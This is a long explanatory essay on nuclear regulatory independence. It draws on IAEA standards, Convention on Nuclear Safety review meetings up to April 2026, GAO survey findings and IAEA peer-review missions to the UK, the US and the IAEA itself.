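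INSAG-17 treats pressure on a regulator as improper when someone bypasses the legitimate channels to influence a particular decision. On this view, an argument that would be proper in a published letter can be improper if made to the regulator over a private dinner. The legitimate channels are open to politicians, companies and campaigners alike. Legislators can change the law, companies can argue about engineering, and anyone can respond to a public consultation.

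The regulator's legal status and powers, including the power to write and enforce safety rules, should come from the highest level of government or parliament. The law should also state general safety objectives. The regulator can then cite an objective when a lobbyist asks why a plant needs another pump, instead of having to negotiate over it.

A regulator needs expertise that does not come from the companies it regulates. INSAG-17 divides this expertise into knowledge of the regulatory process, knowledge of the plants and their operators, and scientific and technical knowledge. A small regulator can buy some of the scientific expertise from a specialist technical organisation, but its own staff must know enough to have a useful discussion with those specialists. The regulator must also pay well enough to compete with industry for staff.

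The regulator should publish its decisions and reasons as far as possible, withholding only things like trade secrets and details that would help someone attack a plant. It should also keep records of the information and opinions it relied on, including what licence holders told it orally.

International contacts support a regulator's independence by giving it knowledge that neither its government nor its industry controls. According to the IAEA report INSAG-17, contact with countries that run the same reactor design is particularly valuable. For example, if a company says that a certain valve never sticks, a regulator abroad may know of cases where it has stuck. Reviews by foreign regulators serve a similar purpose, and INSAG-17 recommends publishing both the findings and the regulator's response.

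A regulator can also lose its independence through internal weaknesses. INSAG-17 warns about vague safety criteria, too little expertise, heavy reliance on a few senior people, and unclear rules for appointments and promotions. If staff think promotion depends on something other than good work, the best ones may leave, and those who remain will find it harder to resist a well-prepared company.

### Independence in law and in practice

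Lawyers distinguish *de jure* independence, which a statute grants, from *de facto* independence, which describes how officials make decisions in practice. A statute can declare a regulator independent even if nobody respects that independence. Canada's Nuclear Safety and Control Act protects independence without using the word "independent". The Institute On Governance's *Regulatory Independence* (2007), a study for the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, noted the omission and argued that the public learns what independence means mainly by watching the regulator at work.

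The commission thought the study had not defined independence well enough, so it added its own legal note. In the note, *institutional* independence means protections built into the organisation. In Canada, commissioners serve fixed terms on fixed pay, and the government can remove them only for cause. The cabinet may give the commission general policy directions but may not control its licensing decisions. *Adjudicative* independence means that each commissioner is free to decide cases impartially. The commission concluded that it had both kinds of independence, though it was judging itself and may have been inclined to reach that conclusion.

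Most of the safeguards in the IAEA standards are institutional, and a lawyer could quickly check a statute for many of them. It is much harder to find out whether a commissioner softened a licence condition because a minister was angry. Good records help, since a court or an auditor can compare the decision with the evidence in the file, but people tend not to record improper telephone calls.

### Can part of a government be independent of it?

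No public regulator is completely independent. Parliament writes the law that governs it, the treasury limits its spending and the government usually appoints its head. Stein argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has never been wholly independent and that this is not necessarily a problem.

GSG-12 acknowledges that a regulator "cannot be absolutely independent" because it works within the national legal and budgetary system. The standards therefore divide decisions between the government and the regulator. The government may decide whether the country should have nuclear power, what the general safety objectives are and how much total funding the regulator gets. The regulator decides whether a particular plant is safe enough. INSAG-17 adds that the law should define and limit political direction, and that a regulator should resemble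 a court more than a ministry when making decisions.

Comparing nuclear regulators to courts somewhat overstates the regulators' independence. According to the legal note in the Institute On Governance study, the Supreme Court of Canada has indicated that the constitution does not guarantee administrative tribunals the independence it guarantees judges. Parliament decides how independent a tribunal should be, so a parliament dissatisfied with its nuclear regulator can rewrite the regulator's statute.

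Dividing decisions between the government and the regulator works well against interference in a single case, but less well against slow pressure. A government that cuts the regulator's total budget three years running, without ever mentioning a particular reactor, has arguably stayed within its own share of the decisions. A critic then has to rely on the separate requirement for adequate resources, and show how much money is adequate.

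The IAEA guide GSG-12 recommends that an independent regulator still be accountable to the government and the public, through means such as regular audits and published reviews. INSAG-17 adds that licence holders and others must be able to appeal against the regulator's decisions. If an audit shows that the regulator is working badly, the government and parliament have the authority and the duty to correct it. A government annoyed about a shutdown could abuse this authority by claiming that the shutdown shows the regulator is working badly. To detect such abuse, it helps to ask whether the criticism came from an already scheduled review, and whether it concerns the regulator's work as a whole or one expensive decision.

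Under the IAEA standards, a regulator should have a frank but formal relationship with the companies it oversees. It does not have to keep its distance from them or treat them as opponents. Inspectors learn more about a plant by talking to its engineers, and they can still refuse the engineers' requests.

### Three groups that challenge one another

After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the IAEA reviewed its safety requirements, found no significant weakness and made a small set of amendments, which went into the 2016 edition of GSR Part 1. This suggests that the wording was sound, but gives less assurance that the requirements worked in practice. The IAEA's *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (INSAG-27), published in 2017, points out that Japan had an advanced nuclear industry and an experienced regulator, and had hosted an IAEA review of its regulation in 2007, but none of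 this prevented the accident. People in the industry and the government had assumed that the plants were safe, and tended not to question that assumption.

INSAG's proposal borrows from reactor design, where engineers use several independent barriers so that one failure does not cause a disaster. It treats the industry, the regulator and the stakeholders as three barriers. The stakeholders include workers, the public, the media, campaign groups and parliament. Each of the three barriers must be strong, which INSAG defines partly as being willing to challenge the others and to welcome their challenges. If the industry neglects safety, the regulator can stop its reactors. If the regulator neglects safety too, the public can demand action from politicians.

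INSAG-27 accepts that most members of the public cannot judge a reactor design, but argues that companies and regulators pay closer attention to safety when they have to explain it in public and answer questions. Some people will misuse the information, but the report rejects this as a reason to withhold it. It also says that parliament should question the regulator and protect it from improper influence.

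The model's main weakness is that the barriers may fail together. INSAG itself says that stakeholders in Japan shared the confidence in the plants' design, so the public was not an independent check on what the engineers believed. Another weakness is that the government designs the whole system and has an interest in the result. Foreign reviews help only partly. The IAEA report INSAG-27 acknowledges that people may see the reviewers as part of the nuclear world, and that reviews may not be fully public because reviewers need to speak candidly.

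### A delayed restart

Suppose a reactor is shut for maintenance, and inspectors find that a flood could disable its backup generators. The regulator wants better flood protection before the reactor restarts, and the work would take four months. Winter is coming, electricity is expensive, and the government wants the reactor running.

| What happens | Safeguard | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
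| Inspectors doubt the company's flood calculations | Expert staff, or outside experts with no ties to the company | The regulator has to accept the company's figures |
| The company wants to restart while the argument continues | The company must satisfy the regulator that the plant is safe | The regulator must prove the danger while the reactor runs |
| A minister telephones the chief regulator | A legal bar on interference in individual cases, and written records | Nobody can tell later whether the call made a difference |
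| The regulator orders the delay | Power to issue binding orders | The order is only advice, and the minister decides |
| The company disputes the order | An appeal on grounds fixed in advance | The company takes its complaint to the minister |
| The government calls the regulator overcautious | Authority to publish the decision and the reasons | The public hears only the government's account |
| The next budget comes up | Stable funding, approved by a neutral body | The regulator learns what a long shutdown costs it |
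| The chief regulator's term ends | Clear criteria of competence for the post | The government can choose someone for being agreeable |
| Parliament asks whether the delay was justified | Audits and foreign reviews, with published findings | Nobody can tell caution from incompetence |

Under the IAEA principles, a plant may continue to operate only if safety assessments satisfy the regulator, so doubt about its safety is a reason not to let it restart. This rule may matter most, because the evidence is usually incomplete when the regulator has to act, as it was for the five American reactors in 1979.

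The minister's call may include a useful suggestion. Under the same principles, regulators should weigh economic and social factors when judging how much protection is reasonable, and should avoid unduly limiting a plant's operation. If temporary flood barriers would give nearly the same protection in three weeks, the regulator should consider them, whoever suggested them. An independent regulator can take the cost of a delay into account, as long as it makes the judgment itself and explains its decision. The minister should therefore put the suggestion in a letter that the regulator can publish.

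Whether an appeal process preserves the regulator's independence also depends on who hears the appeal. A court or specialist tribunal can check whether the regulator followed the law and had evidence for its decision. If the energy minister hears the appeal, the minister regains the power over the decision that the other safeguards took away.

The standards protect a regulator's decisions more strongly than they protect the regulator from retaliation afterwards. GSR Part 1 requires adequate funding, but GSG-12 only recommends a neutral budget authority, and the criteria for appointments are INSAG advice. INSAG-17 also suggests limiting managers' terms and renewing them after a performance review. This makes it easier to remove a poor manager, but it also gives whoever decides on renewal some leverage.

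The government might dismiss the chief regulator before the term ends. Canadian law lets the government remove commissioners only for cause, which would help prevent this, but the passage on independence in GSG-12 has no rule on dismissal. Without a rule like Canada's, the government could replace the chief regulator in the second month of the delay with someone more compliant, who could lift the order the same week using the powers that the standards give an independent regulator.

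## How the treaty's review meetings check each state

The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety check one another's compliance at a two-week meeting in Vienna every three years. No inspector visits a country to check whether it complies.

### One cycle, step by step

Preparations for a review meeting begin about 19 months ahead, according to the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024). The parties elect the officials who will run the review and divide themselves into Country Groups, each of which mixes states with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none. Nobody may serve as an official of a group that includes their own country.

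Each state's National Report is due seven and a half months before the meeting. States with reactors report on all their obligations, while states without them can submit a shorter report, mainly on their laws, regulator and emergency plans. The regulator is therefore one of the few subjects on which every party reports.

The IAEA advises the regulator to write the report, with help from the licence holders. This makes sense for the chapters on fire protection or ageing pipes, because the regulator knows the plants well. It is awkward for the chapter on Article 8, where the regulator has to say whether its own government interferes with its decisions. A regulator that has given in to a minister is unlikely to report it.

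States have about three and a half months to read one another's reports and send written questions, then about three months to answer the questions they receive. A coordinator sorts the questions by treaty article and looks for common themes. A rapporteur drafts a Country Review Report on each state and circulates it to the group two weeks before the meeting. Desirable qualities for a rapporteur include knowledge of safety standards, tact and a willingness to work long hours.

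At the closed Country Group session, the state's delegation gives a short presentation, responds to the main written questions and takes new ones. States from other groups can take part, particularly if they sent questions beforehand. The group then agrees on the final Country Review Report, which should record disagreements and areas of concern as well as praise. The state under review belongs to the group, so it has a say in the report's wording.

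The groups sort their findings into set categories. A *Challenge* is a difficult problem or weakness that the state still has to deal with, such as replacing a generation of retiring inspectors. A *Suggestion* is a step the state should take to carry out the Convention better. A *Good Practice* is something new that has worked in one country and that others could copy. An *Area of Good Performance* is something a state has done well that isn't new. The process follows up on its findings mainly through the next National Report, in which states are expected to explain what they have done about their Challenges and Suggestions.

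In the second week, the rapporteurs present their groups' findings to the full meeting, and each state may respond. The parties then adopt a public summary by consensus. The Country Review Reports go on a password-protected website that only the parties can use.

### A question about the White House

The United States is one of a few countries that publish both the questions they receive and their answers, though it doesn't name the countries that asked. One exchange concerned the independence of its regulator, the NRC. In its National Report of August 2019, the United States wrote that the White House and other executive officials could give the NRC their views on matters such as new rules. Another state asked whether officials gave these "comments and direction" in public.

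The NRC replied that the President has constitutional authority to tell the commissioners his or her views on policy. When the agency proposes a rule, it invites comments from everyone and publishes them. The Energy Department has commented in this way, but there is no outright ban on officials also giving their views privately. As a safeguard, the NRC must explain the reasons and evidence for its final rule, and it would generally have to disclose any information it relied on from outside the public process.

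This answer was fairly frank, since it confirmed that the White House could communicate with the NRC privately, but it left two gaps. If a call from the White House changed a commissioner's mind and the NRC then justified the rule on other grounds, the NRC might have nothing to disclose. The questioner had also asked about direction, but the NRC wrote only about views and comments, so it was still unclear whether the White House could tell the agency what to do.

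The obvious time to press the point was the review meeting due in 2020, but because of the pandemic the parties combined it with the next one, in March 2023. By then the United States had submitted a newer report, and none of the five questions that the NRC filed under Article 8 raised the point again. The longest, in six parts, was about the hot water that power plants release into rivers and lakes.

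One of the five did ask what ensures that the NRC's chair is qualified. According to the NRC's *Answers to Questions From the Peer Review By Contracting Parties*, the law lists no specific qualifications. The President picks the chair from the commissioners, whose backgrounds the President and Senate consider before their appointment.

Another state had asked about the White House years before 2025, when the United States began sending the NRC's draft rules there for review. That state had correctly identified a weak point, but it had no way under the Convention to act on it.

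Such pointed questions about independence seem to be rare, at least in the American record. The NRC listed 16 questions under Article 8 for the 2011 meeting, and none was about independence from the government. States asked about budgets, training, pension rules and a virtual orientation centre for new employees.

States have had more success with questions about resources such as staffing, which is easier to discuss than independence because there are figures for it. One state used information from the NRC's yearly conferences to point out that the agency had recruited almost nobody for several years, and asked how this had affected its competence. The NRC conceded that the lack of entry-level hiring had put its ability to accomplish its mission at risk, and said it planned to hire 25 young engineers and scientists in 2020.

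Even on resources, a state can reply without answering the question. When another state asked which legislation provided for enough money to recruit and keep staff, the NRC mostly listed rules on how federal agencies control spending and hire people. A state dissatisfied with such a reply can ask again at the review meeting in Vienna, but it cannot demand a better answer.

### The April 2026 meeting

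The tenth review meeting took place from 13 to 24 April 2026. The Convention had 81 parties in June 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention*, and 98 (97 states and Euratom) by the time of the 2026 meeting. Only 37 of them had nuclear power plants, even counting those under construction or permanently closed. Iran had still not joined, although several parties interviewed for GAO's 2010 report had wanted it to.

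According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), 87 parties attended the review meeting, and eight of them gave no presentation. Thirteen parties sent no National Report, and 33 asked no written questions. The *Summary Report* says a "relatively high number" of parties only partly met their obligations in the review, a problem the presidents of the two previous meetings had also noted.

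The 13 parties that sent no report have no nuclear power plants, so the missing reports matter little for reactor safety. Some other gaps are more serious. China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets, sent its report late, leaving other states less time to study it. Mexico runs two reactors but asked no written questions. Bangladesh was one of three parties that did not answer the questions they received, even though it was building its first plant, when foreign advice is especially useful.

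Most parties took the questions seriously. Although the process has no penalties, they answered more than 98 percent of the 5,481 written questions, leaving 79 unanswered and answering 156 late. But the number of questions is a poor measure of how thorough the review was. Seven Country Groups heard 79 presentations over five days, so each group covered a little over two parties a day, on subjects ranging from earthquakes to emergency plans. The parties had agreed beforehand to shorten the sessions.

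The groups identified 164 Challenges and 57 Suggestions, or about two Challenges and fewer than one Suggestion per presentation. They also named 22 Good Practices and 207 Areas of Good Performance. The public summary gives only the totals, so outsiders can't tell which states received the criticism or how much of it concerned regulators. The totals are also hard to compare between groups. The parties noticed that groups were evaluating states differently, despite new checklists meant to make them more consistent.

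The summary mentions independence in a passage about staff shortages. Regulators and companies were struggling to replace retiring experts, and the parties said that stable funding was essential for regulators to meet such challenges, plan for the long term and remain independent. But the summary does not define stable funding, name any country that lacked it or specify who should set the budget. The meeting's president recommended that parties describe their own situation in their reports for the next meeting, in April 2029.

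The need for consensus helps explain the vagueness. Russian forces have occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since 2022. The Convention on Nuclear Safety summary refers to Ukraine as "one Contracting Party" that could not meet all its obligations because it had lost control of an installation in an armed conflict. A footnote adds that some parties disagreed about the reporting on the plant. If the parties cannot agree to name the countries in such a well-known case, they are unlikely to name a government for quietly pressuring its regulator.

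Both the president and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, urged delegates to concentrate on technical matters. This probably helps hostile governments meet to discuss subjects such as cooling systems. It is less helpful for judging a regulator's independence, because a government accused of dismissing its chief regulator for political reasons could complain that the accusation was political.

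### What governments thought in 2010

The most detailed evidence of what the parties think of the Convention is now old, and comes from a 2010 GAO report. GAO surveyed 64 parties, and 32 completed the survey. It also interviewed representatives of 17 parties, including eight that had not completed the survey. The 32 respondents operated 404 of the world's 437 power reactors, and GAO found that they were similar to the parties that didn't reply in region, nuclear status and length of membership. This reduces the concern that the low response rate skewed the results.

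Nearly all the respondents said the Convention had helped strengthen nuclear safety in their own countries and worldwide. The benefits they named most often were the duty to have effective nuclear laws and a strong, independent regulator, and the duty to write a National Report every three years. Representatives of China and Pakistan told GAO that the Convention had helped lead their countries to make their regulators more independent.

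The survey results are encouraging, but they are governments' opinions of a treaty they had chosen to join. Many of the officials involved worked for regulators, which benefit from a rule that governments must give them money and authority. The survey did not measure whether any regulator had become more independent. In April 2026 the parties decided to run a new survey on how well the review process works, focusing on recent changes to it.

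There is better evidence that questions from other states can lead a regulator to reconsider a technical rule. After questions about its report for the 2008 meeting, the United States agreed to talk to US state governments and licence holders about stricter radiation limits for workers and the public. It agreed only to talks, but they had a definite subject, and other states could ask about them at the next meeting.

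Half the respondents thought the Convention was less useful because it had no performance measures. Without them, a state can describe its efforts at length but never show that anything has improved. GAO noted that an association of plant operators already published measures such as the number of unplanned automatic shutdowns. It recommended that the United States encourage other parties to use measures in their reports.

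A measure of independence would be harder to design. The parties could record formal safeguards, such as fixed terms for chief regulators, but not private interference.

A lack of resources also limited how well states could examine one another. Half the respondents said it had restricted their ability to attend review meetings, and more than three-quarters said it kept them from sending people to all the Country Groups, which meet at the same time. States with large regulators and travel budgets are therefore the most able to ask hard questions.

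### Candour and public pressure

About two thirds of the respondents to GAO's survey said that the public probably or definitely should not observe the meetings. Their main argument was that closed meetings encourage candour. A regulator may admit to foreign colleagues that its inspectors are badly trained, but it will be more careful if newspapers could report the admission the next day. Some parties told GAO that confidentiality had made their National Reports more comprehensive.

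Supporters of open meetings argue that because the Convention has no penalties, public embarrassment is one of the few things that could make a government change course. Experts on similar agreements had told GAO that publishing each country's progress can strongly influence whether it complies. French officials wanted the media at the opening and closing sessions, and a Norwegian official suggested admitting some campaign groups as observers. Most respondents also wanted the public to have more access to the results, including many who wanted the meetings to stay closed.

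Journalists may now attend the opening session and the part of the final session at which the parties adopt the summary. The Country Group discussions remain closed.

Confidentiality makes more sense for technical weaknesses than for a lack of independence. When inspectors are badly trained, the regulator can use its colleagues' advice to train them better, and the public need not hear the discussion. When a minister is interfering, the regulator usually needs help from parliament, the courts or the press, which are all excluded from the meetings. The government chooses its own delegation, so a regulator who complained about the minister might have to do so in front of the minister's officials.

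The American answers suggest that regulators can sometimes be candid in answers they publish. The NRC published its admission about hiring, and in its answers for the 2011 meeting it also acknowledged that regulatory failures had contributed to the Three Mile Island accident. But American agencies are used to publishing documents, and Congress had reached the same conclusion about the accident decades earlier. A regulator with less legal protection might have been less candid.

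Few countries have published their answers. Three posted them on the IAEA's public website for the 1999 meeting, 11 for 2002, six for 2005 and five for 2008. The United States had put its later answers on the NRC's website but not the IAEA's. They were on the IAEA's site within two days of GAO raising this with the NRC on 15 March 2010, so at least in this case the answers were missing because of inattention.

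National Reports have been easier to find, though the figures for different years are not fully comparable:

| Review meeting | Parties due to report | National Reports on the IAEA's public website |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 46 | 23 |
| 2002 | 53 | 28 |
| 2005 | 55 | 30 |
| 2008 | 60 | 28 (26 elsewhere in GAO's report) |
| 2026 | 98 | 12 at the time of the meeting |

The early figures, from GAO, show publication levelling off at about half the parties. Eight countries that had posted their reports for 2005 did not post them for 2008, including Japan, whose regulator was still inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. There is no sign that Japan was hiding this arrangement, and countries with quite different ones, such as Belgium and Ireland, also stopped posting. But three years before the Fukushima accident, Japanese citizens lost a convenient way to see how their government described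 its regulator to other states.

Since the 2017 meeting, the rule has been that the IAEA publishes every National Report within 90 days after each meeting unless the state objects. This is an improvement, because a government that wants secrecy must now ask for it, whereas previously it could do nothing. The 12 reports public in April 2026 were released well before the 90-day deadline in late July, so that number understates how open the parties are. Even so, most of the reports were not on the site while states were preparing their questions, when a campaign group or a journalist could have pointed out what a government had left out.

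The United States, which told GAO in 2010 that it preferred to lead by example, published its national report later than usual in 2026. The NRC completed *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) in August 2025 but published it in May 2026, a month after the meeting. The previous six reports all came out months before their meetings, according to the publication dates on the NRC's web page for the series, *The United States of America National Report*. The delay may have been purely administrative, but it affected the first American report since the government began changing the NRC in 2025. When the report came out, the page did not yet include other states' questions or the agency's answers.

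### Attempts to tighten the treaty after Fukushima

At their regular meeting a few weeks after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, the parties decided to hold an extraordinary meeting to learn from the accident and consider whether the Convention was good enough. They met from 27 to 31 August 2012 and concluded that, given the evacuations and contaminated land around Fukushima, all national regulators should find ways to prevent severe accidents and limit their consequences. That gave regulators more to do, but the meeting could not strengthen their legal protection, because only an amendment can add to Article 8.

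After the accident, the parties also revised the guidelines for National Reports and review meetings. They can do this by consensus at any review or extraordinary meeting, without asking their parliaments to ratify anything. Better guidelines can prompt a state to explain how it protects its regulator, but they don't oblige it to strengthen that protection.

Switzerland proposed amending Article 18 of the treaty, which covers the design and construction of plants, and in 2014 two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to send the proposal to a diplomatic conference. An amendment needs consensus at the conference or, failing that, the support of two-thirds of all the parties, and three-quarters of the parties must then ratify it. Even then it binds only the states that have ratified it, so a government that disliked a stricter rule could avoid it by not ratifying.

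The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead of the amendment. The declaration is a set of principles to guide the parties "as appropriate". Under it, new plants should be designed to prevent accidents and avoid large or early releases of radioactive material. States should regularly reassess their existing plants and make reasonably practicable improvements in good time. National rules on these matters should take the IAEA's safety standards into account.

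The parties agreed to cover these principles in their National Reports, with special attention to Article 18 and also to Articles 6, 14, 17 and 19, which deal with existing plants, safety assessments, sites and operation. The text in the IAEA guide does not mention Article 8. The principle that refers to safety standards is about rules for preventing and limiting accidents at plants, so it would be a stretch to read it as including the IAEA's standards on independent regulators.

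The Swiss amendment, the only one the parties sent to a conference, would not have directly helped regulators either, because it concerned how companies design and build reactors. Japan's experience gave the parties a good reason to revisit the rule in Article 8 on separating regulators from promoters, but the article still has its 1994 wording.

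## How an IAEA mission reviews a national regulator

An IAEA mission reviews a regulator on site, whereas the parties to the Convention judge it from its government's report. A team of foreign regulators spends about two weeks in the country reading the regulator's documents, interviewing its staff and watching its inspectors work, then writes up where the country falls short of the IAEA's safety standards. The IAEA created the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), which organises these missions, in 2006 by merging several overlapping services. The IRRS had completed 149 missions by the end of 2024.

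The United Kingdom is a good example because it has published the reports of both its full mission in October 2019 and its follow-up in January 2024. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses and inspects British nuclear plants. More than a dozen other bodies regulate radiation in hospitals, factories, transport and the environment.

### From invitation to final report

A government starts the process by sending the IAEA a formal request, usually two to three years before the mission, according to the IAEA's *IRRS home*. The agency can recommend that a state request a mission, and can enclose a draft proposal. The British government made its request in March 2018.

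The host and the IAEA then agree on the scope. A full mission has ten parts, covering the government's responsibilities, the regulator's organisation and management, its everyday work such as licensing and inspection, and its preparations for emergencies. The mission examines independence in the parts on the government and the regulator. A state can leave out particular agencies or types of facility if it gives a reason, and the IAEA then runs a limited mission. The host also proposes policy questions for general discussion. Britain's discussions in 2019 covered how to talk to the public about risk, regulate new technologies, and manage nuclear material and waste.

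Before the reviewers arrive, the country assesses itself, which usually takes more than nine months. Officials answer a long questionnaire, attach evidence, compare their answers with the IAEA requirements and draw up an action plan. The reviewers receive all this two months before the visit, and it influences what they find. For example, British officials had already identified several of the weaknesses that the reviewers later reported, including gaps in coordination between regulators.

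An IAEA coordinator chooses the reviewers, consulting the host to avoid conflicts of interest. A typical team has 12 to 21 experts, and at least half should have taken part in an earlier mission as reviewers or hosts. The team that went to Britain in 2019 had 18 experts from 14 countries, led by Ramzi Jammal of Canada, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Kingdom* (2020).

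The visit lasted from 14 to 25 October. The reviewers interviewed managers and staff, met senior officials from the energy department and ONR, and watched inspections at a nuclear power plant, a hospital, a radioactive waste site and an industrial radiography site. Sixteen authorities took part, too many to examine each on every subject, so the team treated the ones it interviewed as a sample.

The host can comment on a draft during the visit. At the exit meeting, the team presents its conclusions and hands over a final draft. National officials then have a few weeks to check the facts, though the findings do not usually change at this stage. The IAEA aims to finish the report within two months of receiving their comments.

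### Recommendations, suggestions and good practices

The reviewers sort their main findings into three categories:

| Finding | Meaning | British example from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The country does not fully meet an IAEA requirement | The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates radiation in workplaces, should employ more radiation inspectors |
| Suggestion | The country could do better, but the change is not essential to meeting the requirements | The government should consider improving coordination among its regulators |
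| Good practice | The country does something better than reviewers generally see elsewhere | ONR matches its specialists to the work that needs them and plans for future gaps |

Each recommendation or suggestion starts with an observation, quotes the standard it rests on and then gives the advice. Reviewers can be very critical when they have figures, as they were of HSE. HSE was responsible for about 16,500 organisations that worked with radiation, but had the equivalent of 8.6 full-time staff. Inspectors issued some kind of formal notice at 70 to 80 percent of the places they visited. The reviewers concluded that HSE could not oversee these organisations adequately, and cited the requirements that a regulator allocate resources according to risk and have enough competent staff.

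The line between a recommendation and a suggestion is less clear in practice. Suggestions are supposed to draw on the IAEA's guides, which are advisory, but the suggestion to Britain on coordination cites Requirement 7 of GSR Part 1, under which governments must coordinate their regulators. The reviewers presumably thought Britain mostly met this requirement. That is a matter of judgement, and a government commenting on a draft has an obvious reason to prefer a suggestion, the milder of the two.

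### What the reviewers said about British independence

The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024) has two headings on independence, each followed by a single sentence noting that the 2019 mission had no findings in that area. A follow-up team mainly checks what the country has done about earlier findings, so this team had none to check on independence.

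The actual assessment, from 2019, is short. The reviewers noted that the Department for Work and Pensions oversees ONR's governance and efficiency and has no role in promoting nuclear technology. The energy department sets nuclear policy. ONR may give the energy minister factual information, but the minister is not responsible for its regulatory decisions. ONR's board has delegated those decisions to the Chief Nuclear Inspector, a statutory post. The reviewers also noted that a minister may give HSE directions but may not use that power to intervene in a particular enforcement case.

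The reviewers concluded that all the regulators they covered worked independently of outside influence. They cited no requirement because they found nothing to correct, but the relevant one would clearly be Requirement 4 of GSR Part 1, on effective independence.

On paper, ONR would satisfy even the broad reading of Article 8, because the department that oversees it does not promote nuclear power and the department that makes nuclear policy does not take ONR's decisions. But the reviewers' evidence is nearly all about statutes, boards and formal agreements. They did not describe any disputed decision or say whether a minister had ever tried to influence one. They covered ten of the smaller regulators in one sentence, including the Northern Ireland Environment Agency, which is part of a government department.

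Two other points deserved more attention. The reviewers wrote that ONR's agreement with the Department for Work and Pensions keeps it aligned with government priorities while leaving its decisions independent, but they did not discuss what would happen if the government wanted reactors built quickly and ONR wanted to delay one. They also noted that government departments fund the regulators through grants and cost-recovery schemes, but did not say whether the officials who set the budgets are neutral, as the IAEA guide GSG-12 recommends they be.

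A clean result in an IRRS report is therefore good evidence that a regulator is legally independent, but rather weak evidence that it is independent in practice. None of this suggests that ONR lacks independence.

The 2024 team did find a problem that bears on independence, but reported it under national policy. In April 2021 the government published a document stating that Britain's legal framework ensures that all its regulators have enough money and staff. The reviewers learned that some regulators had cut back oversight because of vacancies, and that the government had given regulators new duties without extra money. They recommended that the British government and the devolved administrations provide adequate resources. This time they cited Requirement 1, which requires national policy to take account of the need for resources, and Requirement 3, which obliges governments to provide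 them.

The IAEA lists enough money and staff among the things an independent regulator needs, so findings about shortages bear on independence even when they appear elsewhere in the report. But the shortages the IAEA team described in detail were mostly outside ONR. HSE, for example, complained that it was losing candidates partly because ONR and industry paid about 25 percent more.

### What it means to close a finding

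Follow-up missions normally take place two to four years after the first visit. The British follow-up came slightly later, after an interval that overlapped with the pandemic, and lasted a week. The reviewers closed 19 of the 24 recommendations and 10 of the 19 suggestions from 2019, and made four new recommendations and two new suggestions.

Sometimes a closed finding means the regulator has done what the reviewers asked. The reviewers told the Care Quality Commission, which regulates medical radiation in England, to allocate its resources by risk and seek more inspectors. The commission increased the team from six to ten and planned its inspections according to risk.

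Reviewers can also close a finding because they are confident that the country will finish the work. In 2019 they told the Scottish Environment Protection Agency to develop a competence framework, a training plan and a human resources plan for its radioactive substances staff. By 2024 the agency still had no human resources plan, a quarter of the posts were vacant, and recent recruitment campaigns had failed. The reviewers closed the recommendation anyway, because the agency had made progress on the other parts and they expected it to produce the plan in due course.

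In another case, the reviewers had recommended changing two pieces of legislation, partly to bring a future underground waste site under ONR's control. Britain had changed one and thought the other might take two or three more years. The reviewers closed the original recommendation and issued a new one for the remaining change. This is a reasonable way to keep records, but it makes the number of closed recommendations a poor guide to how many problems a country has solved.

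The reviewers were stricter with HSE. It had secured funding to increase its specialist radiation inspectors from five to nine, but had advertised six times without finding enough suitable people, and its staffing had fallen since 2019. The reviewers left that recommendation open and wrote that there had been very little progress.

Six of the seven experts on the follow-up team had also been reviewers in 2019, so they knew the British system and could tell whether an explanation had changed. But they were also less likely than newcomers to doubt their own team's conclusions, such as the one on independence.

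### The American mission of 2010

The United States hosted a mission in 2010 that covered only the regulation of operating reactors. The reviewers made 2 recommendations and 20 suggestions, and identified 25 good practices. By the follow-up in 2014, they had closed 1 of the recommendations and 19 of the suggestions.

Comparing the 2 recommendations the American regulator received with Britain's 24 is misleading, because the British mission covered sixteen authorities and subjects as different as hospital scans and waste disposal, whereas the American one covered one agency's work on one type of installation. Both British reports warn that the number of findings does not measure the quality of a country's system and that readers should not use it to compare countries.

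The American result also predates White House review of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft rules, which began in 2025. Both visits took place more than ten years earlier, so their conclusions cannot show whether the agency is independent under that arrangement.

### A mission to the IAEA itself

The IAEA uses radioactive material in its own laboratories in Austria and Monaco, and a regulator on its staff oversees them. In 2023 its director general, Rafael Grossi, requested a mission to review this arrangement. Ten experts from ten countries carried it out between 30 September and 9 October 2024, World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024). It was the first IRRS mission to review an organisation that did not belong to a single state.

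The team judged the IAEA's programme well established, but advised it to consider formalising arrangements to ensure the regulator's continued independence. It also called for a review of whether the regulator had enough money and staff. The word "continued" implies that the reviewers thought the regulator was already independent, but worried that its independence relied too much on custom or on the people in charge. In the British reports, "consider" marks a suggestion, so the advice on independence was probably a suggestion too.

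The British reviewers had described formal protections but given little evidence of how they worked under pressure. At the IAEA, the reviewers apparently saw a regulator that worked independently but had too little formal protection. The advice was sensible, because a future director general might be less willing to accept an unwelcome decision about a laboratory.

Unusually, the IAEA both organised and hosted the mission, and two of its own staff were on the team. That makes the criticism more credible in one way, because the agency could have avoided it. The team leader, Carl-Magnus Larsson, was also from outside the agency and had formerly headed Australia's radiation regulator. But an IAEA coordinator normally chooses a mission's reviewers in consultation with the host, which in this case was also the IAEA.

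### Findings across many missions

The IAEA periodically analyses the findings of its missions. Its latest published summary covers 38 missions between 2018 and 2022 and lists the ten subjects that received the most recommendations and suggestions, including radiation safety rules, procedures for issuing licences, staffing and competence, and emergency planning.

The list does not include independence as a separate subject, and the IAEA summary gives no count of findings about it. Some of these findings may fall under "framework for safety", one of the ten subjects, which includes the governmental framework. The list is therefore not evidence that reviewers rarely criticise a regulator's independence. A low count would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that most regulators are independent, that governments with something to hide do not invite missions, or that two weeks is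 too short to find the evidence.

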